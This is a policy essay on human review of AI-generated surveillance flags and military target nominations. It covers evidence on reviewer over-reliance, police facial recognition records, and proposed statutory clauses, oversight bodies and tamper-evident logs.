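Reviewers can still accept most of an AI's errors when they are sent only the uncertain cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where the designers were relying most on human judgement. When people saw the model's suggestions, they accepted 77% of the right ones but also 61% of the wrong ones.

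The evidence is more encouraging for tasks with clear rules and documents to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who failed to respond to a claim. Reviewers followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and people and software together did better than the software alone on most legal requirements. Reviewers can verify a signature or date in a document more easily than they can verify that a stranger is dangerous.

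How reviewers read an AI's answers also affects whether they catch errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people in which researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a language model's answers. Participants who relied on the model least made sure they understood the task and looked for specific passages. Those who relied on it most copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted a falsehood after hesitating over it. An intelligence analyst who reads only the model's summary has no passages to look for, so the original material has to be one click away.

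None of these experiments tested serving intelligence analysts on real flags. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. Participants may be less careful because they know nobody will die if they are wrong, but they also have no supervisor pressing them to clear more cases. The experiments are a reasonable guide to the kinds of mistakes to expect, but it would be unwise to write their percentages into a statute.

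### What police records can show

Live facial recognition provides some of the best public data on AI flags that humans review. London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after using it between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The system gave ten false alerts, eight of them for black people. In four of the ten cases, officers did not stop the person flagged, and they arrested nobody because of a false alert.

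That record is far better than the invented system's, but the reviewers may have contributed little to it. The police were looking for people already on a list, who are much more common on a London street than terrorists are on a flight. The software made few errors for the officers to catch. A careful officer may have spared the four people who were not stopped, or they may just have walked away in the crowd. Ten false alerts are too few to measure racial bias, though eight out of ten is reason enough to investigate it.

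An earlier evaluation, published in 2019 by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, recorded the reviewers' decisions in more detail. Fussey and Murray observed six of the force's trials, in which officers judged 26 of 42 matches credible enough to act on and managed to stop 22 people. Review had removed 16 doubtful matches, but 14 of the 22 people stopped were still the wrong person. The software has improved since then. It is harder to tell whether the reviewers have, because current figures contain so few false alerts.

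The way a force counts alerts can also hide errors. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has a column headed "true alerts unconfirmed". On 12 December 2025, cameras in the city centre scanned 40,766 faces and produced 15 alerts. The force recorded 13 as confirmed true alerts, two as unconfirmed true alerts and none as false. If officers never established who those two people were, the force was assuming that the alerts were true.

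The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports that cameras at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, scanned 2,038 faces over three days that month and produced no alerts. Either nobody on the watch-list of 1,942 people passed, or the system missed those who did. The figures don't show which, and they don't measure the quality of human review.

Arrest totals also don't measure how well reviewers catch errors. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports more than 1,400 arrests since the force began using the technology, with more than 1,000 people charged or cautioned. A charge suggests that officers found the right person, but they may also have done so in cases where no charge followed. To assess reviewers, an outsider would need the flags they rejected, the time they spent, and the later outcomes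 of both approved and rejected cases.

Human review appears to work less well when police search old images for an unknown suspect. British inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know such matches were intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that some investigators did too little to corroborate a match before acting, and that officers relied too heavily on the match in a small number of cases.

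American police have made the same mistake. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes Florida officers treating possible matches as probable cause for arrest instead of as leads to investigate. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology in recent years. These are only the known cases, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without the number of searches.

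### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. Because everyone assumes they can, the policies also give governments a reason to adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

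The second flaw does more damage. A minister questioned about an inaccurate system can reply that a trained officer checks every result. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer for missing the error. Suppose Nadia's analyst had 20 seconds to review the match, an unexplained score and a target of 270 records a day. The log would show which analyst approved the match, but not which manager set the target.

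British police use a face-search tool in the Police National Database that, in tests, was more likely in some circumstances to match black and Asian people wrongly. The UK government nevertheless said policing was "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from this bias. Given the inspectors' findings, that confidence looks misplaced. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, had already said in December 2025 that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

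Defenders of human review reply that agencies have mostly tried it in bad conditions. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green has said that reviewers often have many cases and little time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design, arguing that reviewers must know they may override the system, have the information to do so, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. The West Point cadets and the reviewers of default judgments did catch most of the wrong advice they received.

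Review can prevent a good deal of harm, as its defenders say. Green's argument holds even if some reviewers catch errors, because an agency may rely on review without checking whether it works. Under his alternative, institutional oversight, the agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight is effective. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the proposal.

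Public debate is difficult when a system is secret, but a court or regulator with access to the tests could take the public's place. If reviewers fail the tests, Green's critique is a good reason to refuse the system rather than let officers act on flags that nobody has checked.

### Conditions that help

Reviewers need more than 20 seconds to read a file, but having enough time does not ensure that they catch errors. Stewart and Kukucka let participants look for as long as they liked, and three-quarters still named an innocent man. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which had both less time and poorer images, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

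The evidence on training is mixed. Passport officers with years of practice did no better than students, probably because they seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Facial examiners did better, though they may have had more talent to begin with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the most promising kind of training, in which analysts review cases with known errors and are then told the result.

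Independent evidence helps when the reviewer can check it easily. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer can easily compare Nadia's name with the suspect's, but has no similar way to check a score based on hundreds of travel patterns, even with more time.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same research. Participants in both aircraft experiments decided before seeing it, so their error rates may be lower than those of officers who see the nomination first. Some fingerprint examiners want agencies to reduce over-reliance by removing the software's score and shuffling the list of candidates.

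Independent review is harder to arrange for flagged records, because the analyst knows that the system selected them. The agency can hide the score and ask a narrower question first, such as whether two records describe the same person. It can also mix in records that the system did not flag. Both measures take some time, and neither would work for an attack already under way.

A second reviewer can help a great deal in theory. In the invented example, one reviewer who wrongly approves 10% of false flags leaves about 1,000 innocent people flagged. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce that to 100. The second reviewer would have to examine only about 1,090 approved flags, which would take another 545 hours at 30 minutes each. But the agency would lose some real suspects. If each reviewer dismissed 10% of correct flags, 73 of the 90 would remain after both reviews.

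This calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but often they don't. Both may find the same face convincing, and the second may check less carefully after seeing that a colleague approved the match. British police already use two people for searches of old images. According to the UK government, a trained operator confirms the match and an investigating officer then reviews it along with the other evidence. Yet some of those investigating officers treated the match as proof. The second reviewer is a real check only if they look at different evidence or decide before they know the first reviewer's conclusion.

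## Writing the duty of human review

Reviewers catch more wrong flags when they have time, the original records and the freedom to reject a flag. A statute has to secure those conditions in wording that an agency cannot satisfy just by having a reviewer sign a form. INCLO, a network of 17 civil liberties organisations, has published 18 principles on police use of facial recognition. A drafter could borrow wording from these, from article 14 of the EU's AI Act and from the proposals that Robinson and Suchanow sent to the Special Rapporteur, but could not copy any of them whole.

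### Uses that no review could make lawful

Human review cannot prevent harm that comes from a correct output, as when the Moscow police identified the right protester. It also cannot prevent harm when the reviewer has nothing to check the output against, as when a model predicts that someone with no record will turn violent. A rule should prohibit both uses, because adding a reviewer would only make them look controlled.

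INCLO's list and the prohibitions in article 5 of the AI Act overlap less than one might expect:

| Use | INCLO | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying protesters, journalists, their sources or whistleblowers | Prohibited | Not on the list |
| Predicting what a person will do | Prohibited | Prohibited for crime, if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Inferring emotions or intentions | Prohibited | Emotions only, at work and in education |
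| Sorting people by characteristics such as race | Prohibited | Prohibited when a system infers certain traits from biometric data |
| Facial recognition on live video | Prohibited, along with recorded video | Prohibited for police, with exceptions that include terrorist threats |

INCLO's list covers only facial recognition, so an agency could still use booking data to predict who is dangerous. The AI Act's ban on predicting crime covers any technique, but it exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. Most agencies will say their tools fit this exemption. An inspector could test the claim by checking whether the analyst had such a fact before seeing the score or looked for one afterwards.

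Privacy International warned at a UN event on Saul's position paper that risk models can turn ordinary people into suspects without solid grounds. It proposed that an AI assessment alone should not amount to reasonable suspicion. An agency could still run a model on a whole population under that limit and then investigate everyone the model flagged. A better rule would prohibit outright any predictions about people whom no fact connects to an offence.

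It is harder to argue that no human review could ever make live facial recognition lawful, because London's police reported ten false alerts against 962 arrests. A legislature might still ban the technology because the cameras scan everyone who walks past. That decision is about how much surveillance to accept, and the quality of the reviewers has little bearing on it.

INCLO's ban on identifying protesters is too broad because it could stop police from looking for a man who threw a petrol bomb during a march. A narrower version might read: "No authority may use an automated system to identify, list or track a person because of peaceful protest, journalism, religion or political opinion." The word "list" matters most because it applies the ban when an official adds a name to a watch-list, months before an analyst sees a match.

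### What triggers the review

Robinson and Suchanow would prohibit "decisions made by AI without meaningful human oversight", but they define neither "decisions" nor "meaningful". Their example is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government announced in 2015 to recover welfare debts. Software calculated the debts without human checks, many were unlawful, and people had to prove the system wrong. The proposed ban would have covered Robodebt because the software itself made the decisions. It would do little to protect Nadia, the invented traveller with the suspect's old phone number, because an analyst and a border officer each formally made a decision about her.

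INCLO avoids this problem by making the officer's action the trigger. Under principle 12, officers may not "question, arrest, detain, or take any action" on the basis of a face match alone. A court can establish whether an officer searched Nadia much more easily than it can establish who or what decided she was suspicious.

A drafter could go further and require review of every flag as soon as the system produces it. Reviewers would then remove wrong flags before anyone used them. But they would spend most of their time on flags that nobody meant to act on, and in communications surveillance they would read many more private messages.

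Adverse action is the best trigger for review, but sending a flag to another authority should trigger it too. An agency may take no action itself but send the flag to a foreign partner, whose officers then detain someone. INCLO's *Toxic Surveillance* (2025), its submission to Saul on counter-terrorism, warns that sharing across borders can bypass safeguards such as judicial authorisation.

### The reviewer's conditions

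The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the EU provision as it stood in July 2026. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output and stop the system. They must also be able "in any particular situation" to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and this is the wording most worth using in a binding rule.

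Article 14 mainly places a duty on the manufacturer, which must design the system so that people can do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Under a separate article, the agency must appoint competent people and support them. Outside biometric identification, neither article requires anyone to examine a particular flag. Article 14 also does not address how much time the reviewer needs or whether they can see the evidence behind the output. Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since an analyst can know about the bias and still give in to it.

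INCLO is more specific about the reviewer. It says an officer who searches old images for a suspect must be independent of the investigation and must retrain every year. Independence helps because an investigator who badly wants an arrest may see a resemblance that isn't there. The training covers the law, human rights and how to use the system, but an officer could complete it without showing that they can spot a wrong match. A statute should add a yearly test using flags already known to be correct or false, mixed in realistic proportions.

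The time available for each review depends mostly on workload. At 30 minutes each, the 270 records a day in the earlier passenger example would take 135 hours, or about 17 analysts working eight-hour days. An agency with ten analysts could review only 160. It would have to hire more people or make the system produce fewer flags, and the statute should require it to do so, because managers will otherwise shorten the reviews.

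A rule should name a senior official who answers for the alert threshold, the staffing and the caseload. Robinson and Suchanow want the law to assign responsibility to both state and non-state actors for violations in cross-border intelligence work. This would help when an agency blames its foreign partner or its vendor, but it does not settle who is responsible inside the agency.

Robinson and Suchanow also propose mandatory human rights impact assessments before deployment, covering privacy, discrimination, the right to life and due process, but they attach no consequence to a bad result. INCLO would bar police from introducing a facial recognition system that an assessment finds biased, unnecessary or disproportionate. Police would also have to repeat the assessment every year and shut down any system that fails. A drafter should combine the two proposals and require the assessment to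 include the reviewers' test results. If the reviewers let too many false flags through, the agency could not use the system. This would make Green's demand for evidence that oversight works a legal requirement.

### Corroboration or a second reviewer

The AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

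The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those fields cover most counter-terrorism uses of face matching. This exception depends on a law, so a police chief cannot waive the check on their own authority. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule also would not apply to a match on a phone number like Nadia's.

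INCLO relies on corroboration instead. A face match is only an investigative lead, and officers must find independent, reliable evidence before they act. A witness picking the same person out of a line-up does not count as independent evidence, because the software selected that person for looking like the suspect and the witness may be making the same mistake.

*Toxic Surveillance* describes a failure of human review in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and children for a theft he had not committed. His photograph was only the ninth most likely match, but the analyst judged it the most similar to the thief. A search with another algorithm returned 243 candidates, none of them Williams, and a search of an FBI database returned nobody. The human reviewer made the error, and a second reviewer comparing the same two photographs might well have agreed. An officer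 who asked Williams where he was on the day of the theft would have obtained information that was not in either photograph.

Corroboration is therefore usually more useful than a second reviewer, and a rule should require it before a search, a detention or a refusal of travel. INCLO requires it even before an officer asks a question. That makes sense for a police interview but is too strict at a border desk, where asking a traveller her date of birth may be the quickest way to clear her. A second reviewer is worth adding for long detentions and planned air strikes, provided that reviewer decides before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

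### Emergencies and minimum times

Under INCLO's principle 10, a judge must authorise each use of facial recognition. In urgent cases, a higher-ranking officer who is "wholly independent of the investigation" can approve it, and the police must apply to the judge within 48 hours. This is a reasonable model for authorising a search but less suitable for checking the result, because an innocent person could be held for two days before the police apply to a judge.

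INCLO's ban on acting on a match alone has no emergency exception. If cameras matched a man entering a station to someone believed to be carrying a bomb, officers could not even question him until they had other evidence. Police would probably ignore the rule in that situation, and most courts would forgive them.

It is better to let officers hold the man briefly while a reviewer checks the match. The power should depend on a specific, imminent danger to life. A raised national threat level can last for years, so it should not be enough.

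Some drafters will want a fixed minimum time for every review because of the reports of 20-second checks. Security officials object that people would die as a result, and for urgent cases the objection is sound. If the statute requires ten minutes and an attack is five minutes away, the reviewer must break the law or let the attack happen. A fixed minimum also wastes time on obvious mistakes, and an analyst can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

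The law can protect time for review without fixing how long a review must take. It can require particular steps and leave their length to the reviewer. It can also limit the number of flags per analyst, which prevents hurried reviews on ordinary days without slowing an urgent one. Where there is a power to hold someone, the review does not have to finish before the danger passes.

None of this fully answers the objection for lethal force, because an army cannot kill someone provisionally. Some real attackers will escape because an officer could not verify the target in time. The law of armed conflict already accepts this risk by requiring soldiers to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. A soldier already under fire is in a different position, since they can see the threat and do not need software to identify it.

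### A specimen clause for surveillance flags

> (1) No officer may stop, search or detain a person, or refuse them travel, on the basis of a flag, or send the flag to another authority, until a named and qualified reviewer has examined the source records and approved that action.
>
> (2) The reviewer may approve a search, detention or refusal of travel only after recording a fact about the person, independent of the flag, that supports the action.
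>
> (3) The reviewer may refuse approval, and nobody may penalise a refusal made in good faith.
>
> (4) If waiting would put life in imminent danger, officers may hold the person for up to one hour and check them for weapons while a reviewer completes the review.
>
> (5) An authority that begins targeted surveillance on the basis of a flag must, within 72 hours, complete the review and record a fact about the person, independent of the flag, that supports the surveillance, or end the surveillance. Until the review is complete and the fact is recorded, nobody may read any of the person's messages except the messages that produced the flag.

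The main phrases work as follows:

- "In reliance on a flag" covers cases where the flag was one reason among several. If the clause said "solely", an agency could escape it by adding a trivial second reason.
- "Named" tells a court whom to question. "Qualified" needs a definition elsewhere in the statute, which should include security clearance to see the records and a pass in the yearly test.
- "Source records" means the booking, image or message itself, the reason for any watch-list entry, and any search result that points the other way. A summary does not count.
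- "That action" stops an approval from growing. A reviewer who approves a few questions at the desk has not approved a search of the traveller's phone.
- "A fact about the person, independent of the flag" excludes a second score calculated from the same data. It would include a ticket booked together with someone already under investigation. The reason for a watch-list entry counts only once the reviewer has confirmed, from something other than the data that matched, that the traveller is the person listed.
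- "Made in good faith" protects a reviewer who honestly clears someone who later turns out to be dangerous.
- "Up to one hour" and "72 hours" are judgements. An hour is twice the 30 minutes assumed for an ordinary review, and three days gives an agency time to search records it already holds.

Intelligence agencies will object most to subsection (2). An ally may supply a name and refuse to say why. The reviewer could then approve a stop, but not a search or detention until domestic officials had found a fact of their own. That would sometimes delay action against a real suspect. It would also prevent a foreign government from having a critic detained just by adding the critic's name to a shared list.

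In Nadia's case, the analyst opens her booking and the watch-list entry. The phone number matches, but the name and date of birth do not, and the entry is months old. Nothing else links her to the suspect, so the analyst refuses approval and Nadia catches her connection.

A more cautious analyst might wonder whether the suspect was travelling under a false name and approve a stop. The border officer asks the traveller how long she has had her phone number, and she shows a contract dated after the watch-list entry. The officer has to let her go, because no independent fact supports any further action. If the entry warned of an attack that day, officers could hold her and check for a weapon, but they would have to release her within the hour unless the reviewer had found something to justify holding her longer.

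If a trained model had flagged Nadia because of her travel pattern, the source records would show only an unusual route. The reviewer could approve a stop but would have no independent fact to record. The clause would therefore limit the model to suggesting whom officers might talk to.

### A specimen clause for target nominations

The US Senate Armed Services Committee approved similar wording in June 2026. Its draft defence bill would ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Commanders would keep "ultimate human responsibility". But the military would decide how much judgement is "appropriate", and a commander could be responsible for a strike without having checked anything beforehand.

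An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would write the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that President Trump had just ordered the department to update that directive within 90 days and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A statute would prevent the department from acting on its own to remove the human role.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* says it would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do and require detailed records of how the military selected targets. But a final say is only a veto, and a commander can hold it without looking at any evidence. Responsible Statecraft quotes a critic who objected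 that proposed legislation would leave "high consequence" uses, such as support for lethal targeting, to the approval of a Pentagon undersecretary. An undersecretary would approve a type of use and could not verify who was in a particular house. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, conclude that the efforts in Congress still leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

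The following clause is for armed conflict only. Outside it, a nomination can at most tell police where to look.

> Where an automated system has nominated as a target a person, or a place or vehicle that people may be in, nobody may attack that target unless a commander has, for that attack:
>
> (a) verified from the underlying intelligence that the target is lawful;
>
> (b) confirmed from current information that the target is there; and
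>
> (c) judged that the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive.
>
> A commander who cannot complete these steps must refuse the attack. Whoever carries it out must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

"Nominated" extends the duty to software that only proposes targets, which the CCW text does not cover. "A place or vehicle that people may be in" excludes incoming missiles and uncrewed drones, so a ship could still defend itself against them automatically. "For that attack" rules out blanket approval of a list of names.

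"Underlying intelligence" means the video, intercept or report behind the score. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, paragraph (a) would have prohibited the cursory checks, paragraph (b) the strikes on homes the marked man had left, and paragraph (c) the standing allowance for civilian deaths. The final sentence mostly restates existing law, but it makes clear that a pilot still has legal duties after the commander approves a strike.

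The clause is stricter than Additional Protocol I in one respect. The Protocol requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify a target, while the clause forbids the attack if the commander cannot finish the required checks. Armed forces will ask for the word "feasible" to be added. A drafter could allow it in paragraph (b), since a unit may have no drone overhead, but should keep it out of paragraph (a), because there it would make a shortage of analysts a reason to check less.

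Suppose that during a war a system nominates a van as a rocket team's vehicle because of its route and a phone inside it, and predicts that the van will leave in six minutes. The commander opens the live drone video and sees two men loading launch tubes, which verifies the target and confirms that the van is still there. The van is parked beside a market, so the commander waits until it reaches an empty road and then approves the strike. The whole check takes perhaps two minutes.

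Now suppose the video shows only a closed van outside a house. The route and the phone might belong to a rocket team or to a baker who delivers to one. The six minutes run out and the commander has to refuse. The drone can keep following the van but may lose it, and the men inside may fire rockets that evening. The clause carries this risk, and a defence ministry is entitled to ask a legislature to accept it openly.

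The larger pressure on review comes from volume. Small Wars Journal cites a report in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 to 5,000 targets, a rate "beyond human scope". At half an hour per target, human review would take 2,500 hours instead of 200. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised a similar concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026. The wording of a rule cannot enable a staff that can verify 400 targets to verify 5,000. Since the law requires verification before each attack, the army would have to attack fewer nominated targets or find more people to check them. Few of the 5,000 are likely to be emergencies, so the need for speed in a case like the van's does not justify rushing the review of the rest.

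### How review becomes a formality

An agency can follow both clauses on paper and still have reviewers who check almost nothing. The table lists the most common ways this happens and wording to guard against each.

| Practice | Wording to prevent or expose it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | "The authority shall mix in test flags known to be false. If reviewers approve more than the permitted share, it shall stop acting on the system's flags." |
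| Reviewers spend seconds on each case | "The system shall record how long each source record was open. The authority shall not generate more flags than its reviewers can examine in the time that testing shows they need." |
| Reviewers see only an AI-written summary | "The system shall not accept an approval until the reviewer has opened the source records and stated the supporting fact in their own words." |
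| Managers set quotas | "Nobody shall set a reviewer a target for approvals or for cases closed." |
| Managers punish refusals | "Nobody shall count a refusal against a reviewer in appraisal, pay or posting. A manager who overrules a refusal shall first carry out the review, then sign the decision and give reasons." |

Test flags are necessary because a high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. The agency must remove every test flag before it reaches a border officer. It must also make the tests look like ordinary work, since analysts will soon learn to recognise obvious ones. Military officers can run the same test on old nominations, outside live operations.

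Time records are easier to game but still worth keeping. Thousands of 20-second reviews would not happen by accident, and a supervisor who saw them could ask the senior official responsible for staffing to explain them.

An AI-written summary can be useful if each sentence links to the record behind it, but a reviewer may approve the summary without checking that record. Requiring reviewers to write down the supporting fact helps a little, though a tired analyst may copy it from the summary. Inspectors can look for entries that repeat the summary's wording, and the test flags can include summaries that misstate the record.

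A ban on quotas should cover the number of cases closed as well as the number of approvals. An analyst who has to clear 270 records a day will choose whichever answer takes less time, which is approval if a refusal needs a written explanation. Managers may still plan the work, but they should do it by limiting how many flags come in. For the same reason, the software should not require a longer form for a refusal than for an approval.

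Penalties for refusing to approve a flag are the hardest to prevent by drafting, because the strongest is public blame rather than punishment by a manager. An analyst who clears a man who then bombs a train may face an inquiry and be named in the newspapers, while one who wrongly approves a flag on someone like Nadia will probably never hear about it. Almost anyone in that position would lean towards approval, and legal protection for honest mistakes only partly changes that.

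Agencies can reduce the imbalance by also telling analysts about their wrongful approvals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a possible model in the Senate committee's bill, a repository of system failures and near misses. If a similar register recorded each mistaken flag or nomination that a reviewer stopped, those refusals would count as successes in the agency's own figures.

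## Supervision, records and remedies under secrecy

Intelligence agencies rarely learn about their mistakes from complaints, because most of the people their systems flag never find out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in regulation leave some without redress.

In a recent British case, even GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, did not know about its mistake. Its method of finding new suspects was unreliable for users of one unusual internet application. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that innocent people came under suspicion of terrorism as a result. In five stops at ports or airports, officers detained people, downloaded the contents of their devices and took their biometrics. The people stopped could not have worked out that an app was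 the cause. Martin does not mention AI, but a model using the same data could have made the same mistake.

A binding rule therefore needs safeguards that do not depend on someone complaining. An outside body should approve each system before an agency uses it. The agency should keep a record that it cannot secretly alter, security-cleared inspectors should check that record, and a supervisor should be able to suspend the system. Saul similarly calls for independent regulators, but existing supervisors have only some of these powers.

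### Three national supervisors

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) | TIB, which approves in advance, and CTIVD, which inspects afterwards | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) |
| Mandate | Covert powers of about 600 public authorities | The civilian and military intelligence services | Federal counter-terrorism programmes |
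| Binding powers | Its judges can refuse warrants | TIB can block the use of most special powers; CTIVD can have some datasets destroyed | None; it reports and advises |
| Capacity | £15.31 million for 2025/26 | TIB has three members | Five seats, only one of them filled in April 2026 |

IPCO includes the senior judges who approve warrants. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the office also carried out 393 inspections that year. Its budget then fell by about 4%, although requests for communications data had risen by 31.5% since 2020. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, warned that further cuts could make inspections rarer or shallower.

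IPCO's inspectors now look for AI tools that help agencies apply for powers, analyse the data they collect or decide what to delete, including AI features inside ordinary office software. IPCO is mainly interested in whether AI lets agencies investigate more people and intrude further on bystanders (IPCO, 2025). A panel of six technical experts advises the commissioner, and its members have joined inspections at MI5 and GCHQ.

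These inspections are a start, but the judges still approve only the warrants, not the models that later analyse the data. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) argues that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps on AI and calls for a ban on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

The Dutch inspectors, CTIVD, have published more about how agencies handle data in practice. *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examined bulk datasets, such as airline passenger data, which mostly concern people the services have no interest in. It found that some employees had unlawful access to restricted datasets, though the services had discovered and reported most of these incidents themselves. It found no sign of improper algorithms in the cases it studied.

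CTIVD ruled that some departments had acted unlawfully by exempting bulk datasets from the usual safeguards because they used them for "support" rather than directly for intelligence. Support can include improving AI models, so a binding rule should close the same loophole by covering the data an agency uses to train or test a system, even if nobody has yet acted on a flag.

Ministers accepted most of the recommendations wholly or partly, according to *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, points out that the services had failed in this way before. If an inspector can only make recommendations, it may have to repeat the same ones every few years.

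The American board is currently the weakest of the three. PolicyRisk's *§2000ee Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* explains that Congress tasked it with reviewing the executive's counter-terrorism programmes. It held a public forum on AI in counter-terrorism in July 2024. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving one Republican. Travis LeBlanc, one of those dismissed, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members for a quorum. Without a quorum it cannot open new projects, though The Record reports that staff can continue work the board has already approved.

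A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But the board still had only one member in April 2026, when it published a staff report supporting a major surveillance power. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden telling people not to "fall for it". Whatever the report's merits, a board with a single member appointed by one party cannot give the public much assurance.

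A statute can make a supervisory body harder to disable by allowing members to be dismissed only for serious misconduct and keeping them in post until their successors arrive. It should also transfer the body's approval powers to a court if the body lacks a quorum for, say, 60 days, so that a government can't escape supervision by leaving seats empty.

### Approval, records and suspension

An agency's application to its supervisor should describe the whole system, including its purpose, the data it uses, how many people it is likely to flag and how many reviewers will check those flags. IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, a discussion paper that does not represent the office's policy, sets out questions for each stage of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results. A drafter could require approval before testing on real data and again before officers act on any flag.

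Approval should also expire. Dutch law allows the services to use bulk data from hacking and other special powers for 18 months. A minister can then extend the period by a year at a time, but CTIVD can find an extension unlawful and have the dataset destroyed, subject to appeal. A similar rule for AI would require the agency to apply for renewal each year and report its error rates. The agency should also need new approval to retrain a model or lower a threshold, because either change could increase the number of flags from 10,000 a year to 100,000.

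The supervisor cannot check any of this without good records. CTIVD found that the Dutch logs showed who had queried which data, but often not whether that person had been entitled to, because the rules had changed and staff had moved between departments. A log therefore has to preserve, for each decision, the model version, the threshold, the watch-list entry as it stood at the time, the reviewer's permissions, the records they opened, their decision and reasons, and what officers did next.

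The log must also be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks it can tell if it has been changed. One common method is a hash chain, in which software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry combined with the hash of the entry before. If a manager later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one used to calculate the next. The agency could still recalculate the entire chain, so it should send the latest hash to the supervisor every day. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but once the supervisor has it, the agency can't secretly rewrite anything older than a day.

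A hash chain cannot stop an analyst from entering a false reason or a team from working outside the system. Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists* reports that in 2019 police did not tell IPCO's inspectors about an operation to identify a journalistic source. In 2023, the British foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents and released them only in September 2024. Both cases support Ní Aoláin's call for direct access to operational systems. A statute should also make it an offence to withhold a record from an inspector.

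These logs create their own privacy risk because they list thousands of innocent people whom an agency once suspected. Analysts should not be able to search them for intelligence. But early deletion would destroy the evidence that a wrongly detained traveller needs. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short if the traveller learns of the flag three years later. A better rule would require agencies to keep the record of any flag that led to action until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed, and to delete most dismissed flags once the inspectors have drawn their samples.

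If an inspection goes badly, the supervisor should be able to order the agency to stop acting on the system's flags immediately. The agency could appeal, but the order would stay in force unless a court lifted it. Because a suspension could let an attacker through, a judge should be available at any hour to hear evidence of a specific threat. The order need not close a border post or prevent officers from acting on other evidence.

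### Testing the reviewers

The simplest test is for an inspector to reopen a random sample of past reviews. If a share *p* of the decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong decision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of decisions are wrong and the inspector samples 59, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or slightly under 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

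| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
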